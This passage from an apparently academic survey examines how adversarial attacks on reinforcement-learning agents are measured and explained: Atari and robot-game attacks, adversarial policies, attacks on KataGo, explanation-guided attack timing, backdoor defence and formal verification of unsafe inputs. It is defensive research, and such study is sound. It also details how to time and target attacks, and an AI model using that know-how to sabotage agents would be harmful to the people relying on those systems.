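The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\mathcal G_S$, is the single direction with the largest average squared overlap with the gradients. It has the same shape as an observation, so it can be displayed as an image. To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient

$$\Lambda(S',S)=\frac{\sum_{s_i\in S}\big(g_i\cdot\mathcal G_{S'}\big)^2}{\sum_{s_i\in S}\big(g_i\cdot\mathcal G_{S}\big)^2},$$

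which is the overlap that the main direction from $S'$ achieves on $S$, divided by the best possible overlap. It lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the average squared overlap is 4 along $\mathcal G_S$ and 1 along a second, perpendicular direction. If an attack makes that second direction the main one, the quotient is 0.25. Perpendicular main directions therefore do not necessarily give a quotient of zero.

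In these results, $S$ comes from ten episodes without any change, and $S'$ from another run with the change in the first column.

| Change in the second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| EAD | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
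| Compression artefacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Nesterov momentum is an iterated gradient attack, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between two actions. The first row is the baseline, which compares two ordinary runs. In Freeway, the two runs have almost the same main direction. In Pong, the main direction from one run has only half the best overlap on the other, so a single direction does not describe that agent well.

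All the attacks lower the quotient, but their ranking differs between games. Carlini–Wagner changes the main direction least of the four in Freeway and most in RoadRunner and Pong. Korkmaz proposes using the quotient to help detect different kinds of attack, which would require reference values for each game and possibly for each agent.

The quotient may also be lower because the attacked agent acts differently and so reaches different states, whose gradients might differ even without a perturbation. Comparing the attacked frames with the same frames after removing the perturbation would separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the different states. Rotation can also lower the quotient, which compares images pixel by pixel. Rotating an 84-pixel screen by 3 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about two pixels. A fine pattern moved that far can be almost perpendicular to the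 original, even if the agent still relies on the same features.

The quotient also does not reflect how much a perturbation harms the agent's score. In Pong, compression artefacts left the quotient at its baseline of 0.49, but in the 2023 study they had an impact of 0.96 on a Pong agent's score. If the artefacts were equally strong in both studies, the agent lost nearly every point while its main direction of instability changed no more than it does between two normal runs.

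For SA-DDQN agents, the main directions were concentrated in separate small areas, in different places from those of ordinary agents. Korkmaz calls these unstable directions disjoint. This finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that the two kinds of agent share exactly the same directions. It is compatible with the transfer results themselves, because robust training may move an agent's worst direction elsewhere and still leave the agent vulnerable to the old one.

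Gradient size also varied much more over time for the robust agents in RoadRunner and Freeway, with sharp peaks in some states. These peaks affect the main direction because $\mathcal L(S)$ weights each state by its squared gradient. A state whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' counts as much as 100 of them. The concentrated pattern of a robust agent may therefore come from a few unusual states. Scaling all the gradients to the same length before combining them would test this.

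### Opponents that attack by moving

All the measures so far require adding to or changing the observation. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attackers that can only move their own bodies. The victims were simulated robots playing two-player games. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents.

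Gleave and colleagues kept the victim's weights fixed and trained each adversarial policy for 20 million steps, with a reward only at the end of each game. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls into a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact.

To find out how the attack works, Gleave and colleagues set the part of the victim's observation that describes the opponent to a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

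| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Runner cannot observe the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner cannot observe the blocker's body, it does worse against a normal blocker but wins 99% of the time against the adversary. The attack must therefore work through the runner's observations of the blocker's body, not through physical obstruction. The test is a form of occlusion that measures games won instead of an action value. Hiding one limb at a time would give a saliency map showing how much each limb affects the runner's return. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists blinding observations as a defence, so the same operation can have a practical use.

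The masked-victim test also applies to attacks where there is no clean observation to restore. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the fine-tuned runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, but by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Hiding this new adversary from the runner would presumably help much less than hiding the first, so the test could distinguish attacks that work through the victim's observations from physical ones.

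A separate experiment suggested that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the observation. Adversaries won much less often in a sumo game between four-legged robots, where they controlled 15 position values, than in one between humanoids, where they controlled 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, which could also explain the lower win rate.

### Unusual activations

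Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victim's activations, the outputs of the units inside its policy network. Two layers of 64 units give a vector $h$ of 128 numbers at each time step. They collected 20,000 such vectors while the victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of 20 bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

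Each Gaussian in the mixture has a weight $w_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$. A low value of $\log p(h)$ means the activations $h$ are rare in normal play. The adversary caused less likely activations than any other opponent did. Normal opponents other than the original usually caused activations almost as likely as those in a held-out sample from play against the original opponent.

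This measure suits attacks that leave no perturbation to map. Unlike the promotion-suppression ratio (PSR) and the IS, it requires only a record of normal play, not a clean version of the attacked observation. Researchers can also apply it to attacks on pixels or to world-model agents, whose internal state some of the attacks described earlier target directly.

A second analysis used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In the game Kick and Defend, the activations against adversarial, random and normal opponents formed separate groups, and those against adversarial opponents were the most spread out. The separation agrees with the mixture model, but the spread is less reliable because t-SNE does not preserve distances between distant points, and Gleave and colleagues chose its main setting because it gave the clearest plot.

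However, unusual activations do not explain why the victim loses. An opponent that moved at random caused activations only slightly more likely than those the adversary caused, but it won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In humanoid sumo, even some normal opponents caused activations as unlikely as those the random opponent caused. The victims can evidently cope with many unfamiliar situations.

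The victim's failure may also cause the unusual activations, rather than the reverse. A runner that has lost its balance observes its own body in positions that are rare in normal play, and this alone produces unusual activations. An analyst could reduce the problem by using only the time steps before the runner starts to fall. If the activations became unusual only after that point, the failure would have caused them.

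### Changing the activations

Showing that activations cause a failure requires changing them. *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) did this to defend agents that play Atari games. It placed an attention module between the agents' first and second convolutional layers to produce a map with high values where the input matters to the decision. Under a PGD attack, multiplying the perturbed activations by this map removed much of the perturbation from regions where the map had low values.

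The average scores over ten episodes, for the same trained network with and without this step, were:

| Game | No attack | Attack | Attack with recovery step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 96.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,826 | 253 | 687 |
| Space Invaders | 734.5 | 42 | 170 |

The step helped, but most of the damage remained, and the improvement in Breakout was smaller than the standard deviation of 6.8. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, multiplying by the map restored the original action in 36% of cases in Breakout and 22% in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 25% and 11% for a random choice among their four and nine actions. In Space Invaders the rate was only 2.6%, although the score quadrupled. The agent evidently did not need its original action to do better, which is another reason to measure return as well as actions.

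Some of the attack's effect thus passed through activations outside the highlighted regions. The amount is uncertain because the attack also disturbed the attention map. Bykovets and colleagues found that maps learned without adversarial training were generally unsuitable for the purpose. They also point out that the attacker did not know about the recovery step, and that an attack designed to counter it might succeed.

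### Matched positions in Go

Board games allow a cleaner comparison because an analyst can change a position by a single stone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people do. In one successful attack, KataGo fails to detect in time that a cyclic group, a ring of connected stones, is about to be captured.

To find where the error arises, the researchers recorded activations in each main convolutional layer for pairs of positions in which swapping the colours of one or a few stones completed or broke the ring. In some of these pairs, the swap did not change whether the group was doomed, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The researchers also used control pairs, in which the ring was already broken and the swap affected neither the ring nor the game. They ran the network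 without KataGo's usual search through future moves.

These pairs supply the matched counterpart that Gleave and colleagues' robots lack. A difference that appears when a ring closes but not in the control pairs is probably a response to the ring. The largest values increased from earlier to later layers. This does not locate the error, because a large difference in the final evaluation would probably come with large differences just before it. A more direct test would be to copy one layer's activations from the broken ring to the closed one and check whether the evaluation changes.

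The researchers also compared versions of KataGo from before and after its developers began training it on such positions. That training has not removed the weakness. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. KataGo then received further adversarial training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new cyclic group was larger and more oblong. An activation measure built around the original shape might have missed it, but a label for cyclic groups in general would cover both.

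### Network dissection for an agent

For classifiers, network dissection compares the regions where a unit is active with labelled objects in a collection of photographs. For an agent that has only seen Pong, the collection has to consist of game states instead, with labels such as "the ball is above the paddle". Robots that observe joint angles have no image regions to compare, but the method's score, intersection over union (also called the Jaccard score), can be computed over states instead of pixels.

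*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to this. It matches units with logical formulas in the card game Blackjack and in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. In Blackjack, one unit has a score of 0.92 for "the player's total is 17 to 21". Its output weight is 0.37 for taking no more cards and 0.16 for taking another. If these weights apply directly to the action scores, an attack that lowered the unit's activation by 1 would lower the first action's score by 0.21 relative to the second's. That would connect a named concept to the gap between two actions, which neither the PSR nor a saliency map does.

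High Jaccard scores can be misleading when a concept is common. Another Blackjack unit scores 0.89 for "the total is not 9, 10 or 11". If all totals from 4 to 21 were equally frequent, this concept would be true in 15 of 18 states, and a unit that was always active would score 0.83. The unit's 0.89 needs to be compared with that baseline.

The paper also tests its explanations by changing the state. In LunarLander, one unit responds when the craft is to the right of the landing pad and supports firing the left engine. Moving the craft changed the unit's activation and the agent's decision as predicted. But the craft's position also affects other units, so switching off only this unit would be a stricter test of its role.

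Several units may also represent a concept together. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to look for such concepts in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the network's activations $g$ to compute a score $w_k^{\top}g$ for each possible answer $k$, such as one, two, three or four empty targets. Training the probe on normal play and applying it during an attack would show whether the agent's internal count of empty targets becomes wrong. But the probe can also make errors just because the activations are unfamiliar, so its errors under attack would need to be compared with its errors in unusual states without an attack.

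The attacks an analyst can detect also depend on which concepts and layers they examine. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that decide through layers of named concepts, including relations between objects, and used them to find a previously unknown misalignment in Pong. Relations matter for attacks on games like Pong because the right move depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, not just on whether a ball is present. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero network that plays the board game Hex. They found concepts for short-term endgame play mostly in the last layers and concepts for long-term planning in the middle layers, so an analyst who checks only the last layer could miss an attack that disrupts a plan.

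Labels must also describe the actual state of the environment. An observation attack changes what the agent sees but doesn't move the ball, so a ball detector that responds to another location is wrong. When an opponent following an adversarial policy lies on the ground, a unit that detects this is working correctly, and the error lies in how later layers use the information. None of these concept studies appears to have tested its agents under adversarial attack. The Go experiments did examine an attacked program, but they compared whole layers without assigning concepts to individual units.

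## Timing, whole episodes and formal verification

Saliency maps, perturbation directions and activation measures mostly describe single frames. Other measures identify the moments when a wrong action matters, or determine how an attack affects a whole episode.

### Confidence as a timing signal

An attacker who can perturb or spare each of an episode's $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible schedules. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the search through these schedules with a rule of thumb. They measured the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions,

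$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s),$$

and attacked only when it reached a threshold. For DQN agents, they first turned the action values into probabilities with a softmax at a temperature of 1.

In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, the agent strongly prefers "up" in frame 84, when the ball is about to arrive, and a small perturbation makes it move down and miss. In frame 25, the ball is far away, the gap is below the threshold, and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues compared their schedule only with an attack on every step. They did not test an attack on a randomly chosen quarter of the steps, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the timing.

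A large gap does not necessarily mean that a mistake would lose much return. For a DQN agent, the two are at least related. By the performance-difference identity, the highest action value minus the lowest is the most return that a single action can lose, provided the values are accurate. But the softmax distorts this difference. With two actions and a temperature of 1, the gap is $\tanh(\Delta Q/2)$, where $\Delta Q$ is the difference between their values. Mistakes that lose 10 and 100 units of return therefore both give a gap above 0.999.

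For agents that output probabilities directly, such as those trained with A3C, the link is weaker. If "up" is always slightly better than "down", training can keep raising its probability until the agent almost never moves down, which makes the gap large even though moving down would hardly matter. The gap can also be too small. Kos and Song (2017) point out in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that Pong's six actions have only three different effects. An agent that is certain to move up but splits its choice evenly between two equivalent "up" actions has a gap of 0.5 instead of 1.

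Steps with a small gap can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose the ball is ten steps away and the paddle has to move up six places. After two wrong moves, the paddle has eight steps to move eight places, so the agent can still recover, but a third wrong move loses the point. An attacker who waits for a large gap would skip the first two moves, and without them the third would not lose the point.

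### The value estimate as a timing signal

Kos and Song used the agent's estimate of the state value instead. They reasoned that an attack should do most harm when the agent is close to a reward, so they perturbed only frames in which the estimate was above 1.4. Against an A3C agent playing Pong, this meant perturbing about 120 frames per episode, and it did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode. The benchmark *ARB4WM* later found something similar for evenly spaced attacks, as perturbing every sixth frame barely harmed its most robust agent.

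Run length confounds the comparison. The value estimate changes slowly, so the frames above the threshold probably come in long runs, while the blindly chosen frames are isolated. Ten wrong moves in a row do more harm than ten scattered ones in almost any part of a rally. Perturbing runs of the same length at random times would separate the effect of timing from that of run length. Another of Kos and Song's results suggests that runs matter. When they computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame but also applied it to the frames in between, the attack was as effective as when they computed a new one for every frame.

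A high value also means only that the agent is doing well. After a shot the opponent cannot return, the value is high but the agent's next moves are irrelevant. When the agent is about to lose a point it could still save, the value may be low even though the next move could decide the point.

Both studies date from the first year of research on attacked agents, and their networks and attacks are long out of date. Researchers still use the two signals from these studies as baselines for later methods.

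### Predicting the result of an episode

Both signals come from the agent's own outputs, which may be wrong. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead tried to learn the importance of each step from results. It needs only recorded episodes, each with its states, actions and final reward, and no access to the agent's network.

A recurrent network first condenses every step of an episode into a short vector, and a second small network condenses the episode as a whole. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs to similar inputs, then assigns each step a number

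$$f=\alpha_1f_{\text{step}}+\alpha_2f_{\text{episode}}.$$

The first part is similar for steps that resemble each other, and the second for steps from episodes that resemble each other. Finally, a linear model predicts the reward $y_i$ of episode $i$ from the numbers $f_{i,t}$ of its steps:

$$y_i=\sum_t w_t f_{i,t}+\text{noise}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. For games that end in a win or a loss, the same sum feeds a softmax that predicts the outcome.

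In the main version of EDGE, the weights are the same for all episodes, so step 40, for example, is equally important in each. This makes sense for an agent that repeats one winning shot against a predictable opponent, but much less sense if the rallies differ. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the steps in a particular episode that correlate with the important ones, and also describe a version that computes separate weights for each episode.

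A step can also predict the result without influencing it. In a Pong game that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss almost perfectly, but once the ball has passed the paddle, no action can prevent the loss.

The fidelity test checks for influence directly. Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken run among the steps that a method ranks highest, replay the episode up to that run, replace the agent's actions during the run with random ones, and let the agent finish the game. The score is

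$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $l$ is the length of the run, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in the final reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest change possible. If a run covers 5% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is −2.3. If it takes 20% of the episode to cause the same change, the score is −0.9. Lower scores are better, and EDGE had the lowest in all three games that Guo and colleagues tested, ahead of attention-based models and gradient saliency applied to a reward predictor.

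### Finding the steps that do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, turned the question round and looked for steps at which the agent could do anything without changing its return. They trained a second network, the mask, that watches the game and decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a random different one. If $\bar\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with the mask switched on, the training problem is

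$$\min_\theta\ \big|J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi_\theta)\big|\quad\text{with at least a share } c \text{ of the actions replaced.}$$

Without the condition on $c$, a mask that never replaced an action would solve the problem. A step is important if the mask is unlikely to replace the agent's action there. In Pong, the mask kept the agent's actions while the ball approached the agent's paddle and replaced them while the ball flew towards the opponent.

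This method tests influence, because training the mask involves changing the agent's actions and observing the result. It also accounts for combinations of steps. If the agent can still succeed after one wrong move but not two, the mask has to protect at least one of the steps, although the choice between them may be arbitrary. Over ten games, the return with the mask differed from the original by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most.

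The absolute value in the objective is useful for imperfect agents, whose return might rise if random actions replaced their worst ones. A mask trained to maximise the return would randomise the actions at those steps and label the steps unimportant. Cheng and colleagues found that maximising the return gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents, but they concede that their own objective has a related weakness. If replacing one action lowers the return by 5 points and replacing another raises it by 5, replacing both leaves the return unchanged, and both steps can look unimportant.

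Cheng and colleagues used a version of EDGE's fidelity test but described higher scores as better, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. StateMask had the best scores in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues attribute EDGE's poor results in long games to its statistical model. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2025, says that methods trained on recorded episodes depend on the quality of those recordings and have trouble with states that never appear in them.

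### Attacks guided by explanations

Both groups then used their explanations to choose when to interfere with an agent. Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of selecting 10% of the steps, including the value estimate and the gap between the highest and average action values. This gap comes from a method called LazyMDP and closely resembles Lin and colleagues' measure. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate in percentage points.

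| Game | Value estimate | Action-value gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −36.2 | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −14.8 | −28.9 | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −33.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −18.6 | −25.2 | −0.3 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −72.0 | −70.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask did the most damage in every game, but in Connect 4 and StarCraft II its lead over the next method was smaller than StateMask's standard deviation. The value estimate was almost useless in Pong, the one game in which Kos and Song had found it effective. The two experiments used different agents, and Kos and Song perturbed frames while Cheng and colleagues replaced actions. Still, the Pong result fits the suspicion that runs of consecutive frames partly explain Kos and Song's success.

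In theory, the action-value gap should do very well here. If the average is over equally likely actions and the values are accurate, the gap equals the expected loss in return from one random action. But it did worse than StateMask in all five games, which suggests that the value estimates were poor, or that many wrong actions in one episode reduce the return by more than the sum of their separate effects.

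EDGE's results depend heavily on the experiment. In Pong, Guo and colleagues reported a drop of 65.5 points, close to the 63.0 that Cheng and colleagues measured. In You Shall Not Pass, Guo and colleagues reported a drop of 35.1 points, but Cheng and colleagues measured only 2.6. The two experiments differed in the number of attacked steps and probably in the agents. EDGE's lead in this game is small even in Guo and colleagues' table, where the weakest of the four alternatives caused a drop of 29.3. Neither paper's main table includes steps chosen at random, so readers can compare the methods with one another but not with chance.

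The February 2025 survey concludes from this work that more faithful explanations guide stronger attacks, and warns that better interpretability tools can make agents more vulnerable. This is not an independent assessment, because all three of its authors also worked on StateMask and one worked on EDGE. The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion, because the fidelity test and the attack are nearly the same. Both replace actions at the highlighted steps and measure the damage, although EDGE's attack applies the highlighted steps to new episodes. A method that does well on one can therefore be expected to do well on the other. A better test of the survey's claim would use the explanation to time a different kind of attack, such as one that perturbs the observation.

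### Defences guided by explanations

Guo and colleagues also applied EDGE to a runner that was losing to one of Gleave and colleagues' adversarial blockers. In the games the runner lost, EDGE identified the steps where the blocker deliberately fell over as important. Hiding the blocker from the runner at these steps raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points when other methods chose the steps. Hiding the blocker only at some steps might harm the runner's play against normal opponents less than hiding it throughout, but the published result covers only games against the adversary.

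Explanations have been less useful for correcting an agent's ordinary mistakes. Guo and colleagues looked for better actions at the critical steps of lost games and stored them in a table for the agent to consult. Cheng and colleagues continued the agent's training from the critical steps. Win rates rose by less than three points in both cases. According to the survey, training only from critical steps easily causes overfitting, and later work by Cheng and colleagues mixed in ordinary starting positions to prevent it.

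The survey also describes SHINE, a defence by Yuan and colleagues against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. SHINE finds the steps at which a trigger is probably active, identifies the features of the observation that matter to the agent's choice of action at all of those steps, and retrains the agent to ignore those features. It is one of the few methods that identify both the important steps and the important features. The same combination would suit attacks on observations, because a saliency map is most informative at the steps where a wrong action is harmful.

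### The Adversarial Rate

Running an agent for many episodes can miss rare failures. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a network never breaks a stated rule, or to find all the inputs for which it does. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it to measure how much of the input space is unsafe. The rule has two parts, a condition $\mathcal P$ on the input, such as "there is an obstacle on the left", and a condition $\mathcal Q$ on the output that describes the forbidden behaviour, such as "move left". The Adversarial Rate of a network $\mathcal N$ is

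$$\text{AR}=100\%\times\frac{\text{volume of }\{x:\mathcal P(x)\text{ and }\mathcal Q(\mathcal N(x))\}}{\text{volume of }\{x:\mathcal P(x)\}}.$$

ProVe, the tool that computes the Adversarial Rate, works with intervals. It takes a box of inputs, such as all $x$ between 0 and 1, and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output. If the whole output range satisfies the rule, every input in the box is safe. But the ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two units both output $x$ and a unit in the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval subtraction treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. If ProVe cuts the box into ten equal pieces, the range for each piece shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. ProVe keeps cutting each piece until it can classify it as safe or unsafe, or until the piece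 reaches a minimum size. The Adversarial Rate is the total size of the unsafe pieces, and their positions form a map of the unsafe inputs.

Corsi and colleagues tested trained networks on two tasks. In Jumping World, an agent crosses a grid with randomly placed obstacles. It observes its own noisy position, readings from four obstacle sensors and the target's position. The noise covers exactly one cell, so the unsafe inputs can be drawn on the grid. In the other task, a simulated wheeled robot navigates without a map, using 15 distance readings and the direction and distance of the target. For each network, Corsi and colleagues counted collisions in ordinary episodes and then in episodes that started near the unsafe inputs ProVe had found.

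| Task and training algorithm | Collisions, ordinary start | Adversarial Rate | Collisions, start near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Robot navigation, PPO | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Robot navigation, TD3 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

For the robot, the high numbers in the last column come from weaknesses of the individual network rather than from difficult locations, such as those close to a wall. Corsi and colleagues showed this by starting four other networks near the first network's unsafe inputs. These networks collided in only 1% to 3% of episodes, about as often as from an ordinary start.

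The maps for Jumping World support this. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had unsafe regions in different parts of the grid. The regions also moved while a single network was training. The value for one cell at the right edge rose from 0.003 to 0.033 between updates 440 and 500, and the value for a cell at the left edge fell from 0.062 to 0.021 between updates 440 and 480. The agent's performance hardly changed during this period. Retraining an agent near its unsafe inputs may therefore only move them elsewhere.

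Larger networks had higher rates. In Jumping World, the average rose from 0.09% for two layers of 32 units to 0.20% for six layers of 256, and in the navigation task from 1.7% to 4.6%. Corsi and colleagues recommend small networks for safety-critical tasks. This is a reasonable precaution but not an established rule, because their averages cover only four networks per size, the number of layers and their width mostly increased together, and rates in the navigation task varied widely. The type of activation function made no consistent difference.

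The Adversarial Rate gives equal weight to every input, whether or not the agent encounters it. In Jumping World, each network took about 120,000 actions in testing without a collision. If a tenth of these actions had been next to an obstacle and the inputs had been spread evenly, a rate of 0.07% would have produced about eight collisions. The agents evidently visit the unsafe regions less often than the regions' size suggests. An attacker who can alter the observation may still be able to push the agent's input into one, but the rate does not show how large a perturbation this would take. To find out, an analyst would have to measure the distance from the observations in normal play to the nearest unsafe region.

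### Model checking an attacked policy

Corsi and colleagues' rules concern only the next action. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, calculate an attack's effect over a whole episode. Their method requires a complete description of the environment, with every state, every action and the probability of each result. Fixing the agent's policy leaves one action per state and turns the environment into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. A model checker, a program that analyses such systems exhaustively, can then compute the probability of any event that a logical formula describes.

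The formula can refer to time and order. $P(F_{\le100}\,\textit{collision})$ is the probability of a collision within the first 100 steps, and other formulas can require one event to happen before another. To measure an attack, the program rebuilds the chain with the actions that the agent takes when it sees the perturbed states. Gross and colleagues call the absolute difference between the probabilities with and without the attack the property impact. For example, if a hypothetical attack raises the chance of a collision per step from 0.1% to 1%, the probability of a collision within 100 steps rises from 9.5% to 63.4%, and the impact is 0.54. The program doesn't sample episodes, so the result has no statistical error, but its accuracy depends on the description of the environment. The absolute value also hides the direction of the change, so an attack that prevents collisions can have a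 high impact too.

This measures the effect of one particular attack. To find the worst case, Gross and colleagues collect all the actions that a permitted perturbation of one chosen feature could make the agent take in each state. The model checker then finds the combination of these actions over the whole episode that makes the event most likely. A policy is $(\epsilon,\alpha)$-robust if no perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$ can change the event's probability by more than $\alpha$.

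The table compares the impact of three attacks on DQN agents. The first uses FGSM on one feature of the observation, the second uses FGSM on all features, and the third is the worst-case attack on one feature.

| Environment and event | FGSM, one feature | FGSM, all features | Worst case, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi keeps driving with a passenger and never finishes the job | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
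| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Blackout of a power grid within 100 steps | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Bankruptcy of a stock trader | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

An attack on all features can have more impact than the worst-case attack on a single feature, as it does for collisions and blackouts. But more interference is not always more effective. To strand a passenger, the taxi first has to pick one up, which takes several correct decisions. Gross and colleagues found that attacks on a single feature do better when the event requires the agent to get some things right. The gaps between the first and last columns are also large, so a low impact under FGSM is weak evidence that the agent is safe. For the event in which the taxi drives on forever without a passenger, the worst-case analysis found an impact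 of zero. This proves that the agent is robust for this event and this feature, which no number of test episodes could do.

The method can also produce a kind of saliency map. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, Gross and colleagues calculated each pixel's property impact on the probability that the chicken crosses the road. The important pixels lay along the chicken's path. This agreed with the results of a method by Chan and colleagues, which estimates each pixel's effect on the reward from sampled episodes (300 per pixel here). Such a map shows how attacking a pixel changes the outcome of the game, whereas most saliency maps show only how a pixel affects the network's output. An interpretability score that used this map as its mask would therefore come much closer to measuring harm.

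Adversarial training on one feature made the taxi agent more vulnerable to attacks on all the others. Gross and colleagues trained the taxi for 5,000 more episodes while attacking the feature that had allowed the endless drive. The impact of that feature fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of every other feature rose to 1. Only a test of every feature could reveal this side effect.

### How far the exact methods reach

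Both methods become impractical for agents that play from images. Deciding whether a network can break a rule is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and measuring the size of the unsafe region is harder still. Corsi and colleagues' networks had 8 or 17 inputs. Halving each of 17 inputs once gives 131,072 boxes, which a computer can handle, but halving each of a Pong agent's 28,224 inputs gives a number of boxes about 8,500 digits long. ProVe does not have to cut every input, and a variant called Counting-ProVe estimates the rate from samples with a statistical guarantee. But Counting-ProVe is unreliable for rates below about 1%, so the safest networks still require the exact method.

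The number of states limits model checking more than the size of the network does, because the program runs the network only once for each state and perturbation. The program must store every state the agent can reach, and worst-case analysis needs more memory than analysis of a single attack because it follows several actions per state. Gross and colleagues used environments with a few whole-number features, such as a taxi's position and a fuel level of up to ten. They assume that the policy has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state, which excludes world-model agents and many agents trained with A3C.

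### Preference, return and stated rules

An attack can seem serious or minor depending on whether it is measured by the preference gap, the return or the probability of a forbidden event. Suppose a robot can take a long route that always earns 88 points, or a shorter one that earns 90 but has a 1% risk of a fall down the stairs, in which case it scores −300. The short route is worth 86.1 on average, so the robot prefers the long one, and an attack that diverts it reduces the expected return by 1.9 points, or about 2%. With a softmax at a temperature of 1, the preference gap is 0.74, which suggests a critical moment. If the designer had divided all rewards by ten, the gap would be 0.09, although the physical situation would be the same. With either reward scale, the attack raises the probability of a fall from 0 to 1%. If the owner tolerates a risk of only 0.1%, this is a serious failure,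 even though the return falls only slightly.

In the taxi example, by contrast, an attack on all features that stops the taxi from ever picking up a passenger would destroy its return, but scores zero for stranding passengers. A formula covers only the event it describes, so an analyst has to think of the danger in advance. Lin and colleagues' second attack targeted an event of this kind by trying to lead the agent to a chosen state. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of five games when the state was less than 40 steps away. A reward-based score would have recorded such an attack only if the chosen state was a bad one.

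The measures also differ in the attacks they can describe. The preference gap depends only on the agent's normal outputs, so it can suggest when to look for damage but is the same for every attack. EDGE and StateMask need no perturbation and can be applied to adversarial policies, as EDGE's analysis of the falling blocker shows. Model checking can in principle also handle altered dynamics, because the analyst can change the model's transition probabilities and recompute the result. For a small environment with a known danger, model checking is the most informative of the three approaches. For an Atari agent, the closest practical substitute is to replace actions at selected steps and measure the return.

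## Do the measures show what they claim to show?

Replacing an agent's actions and measuring the return shows directly whether a step mattered. A saliency map is less direct because someone has to infer from it what the agent is doing. The interpretability score (IS) depends on the same inference because its mask comes from a saliency map. Researchers have tested these maps by changing the game to see whether the inference still holds, and by building attacks that alter both the map and the agent's decision.

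### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

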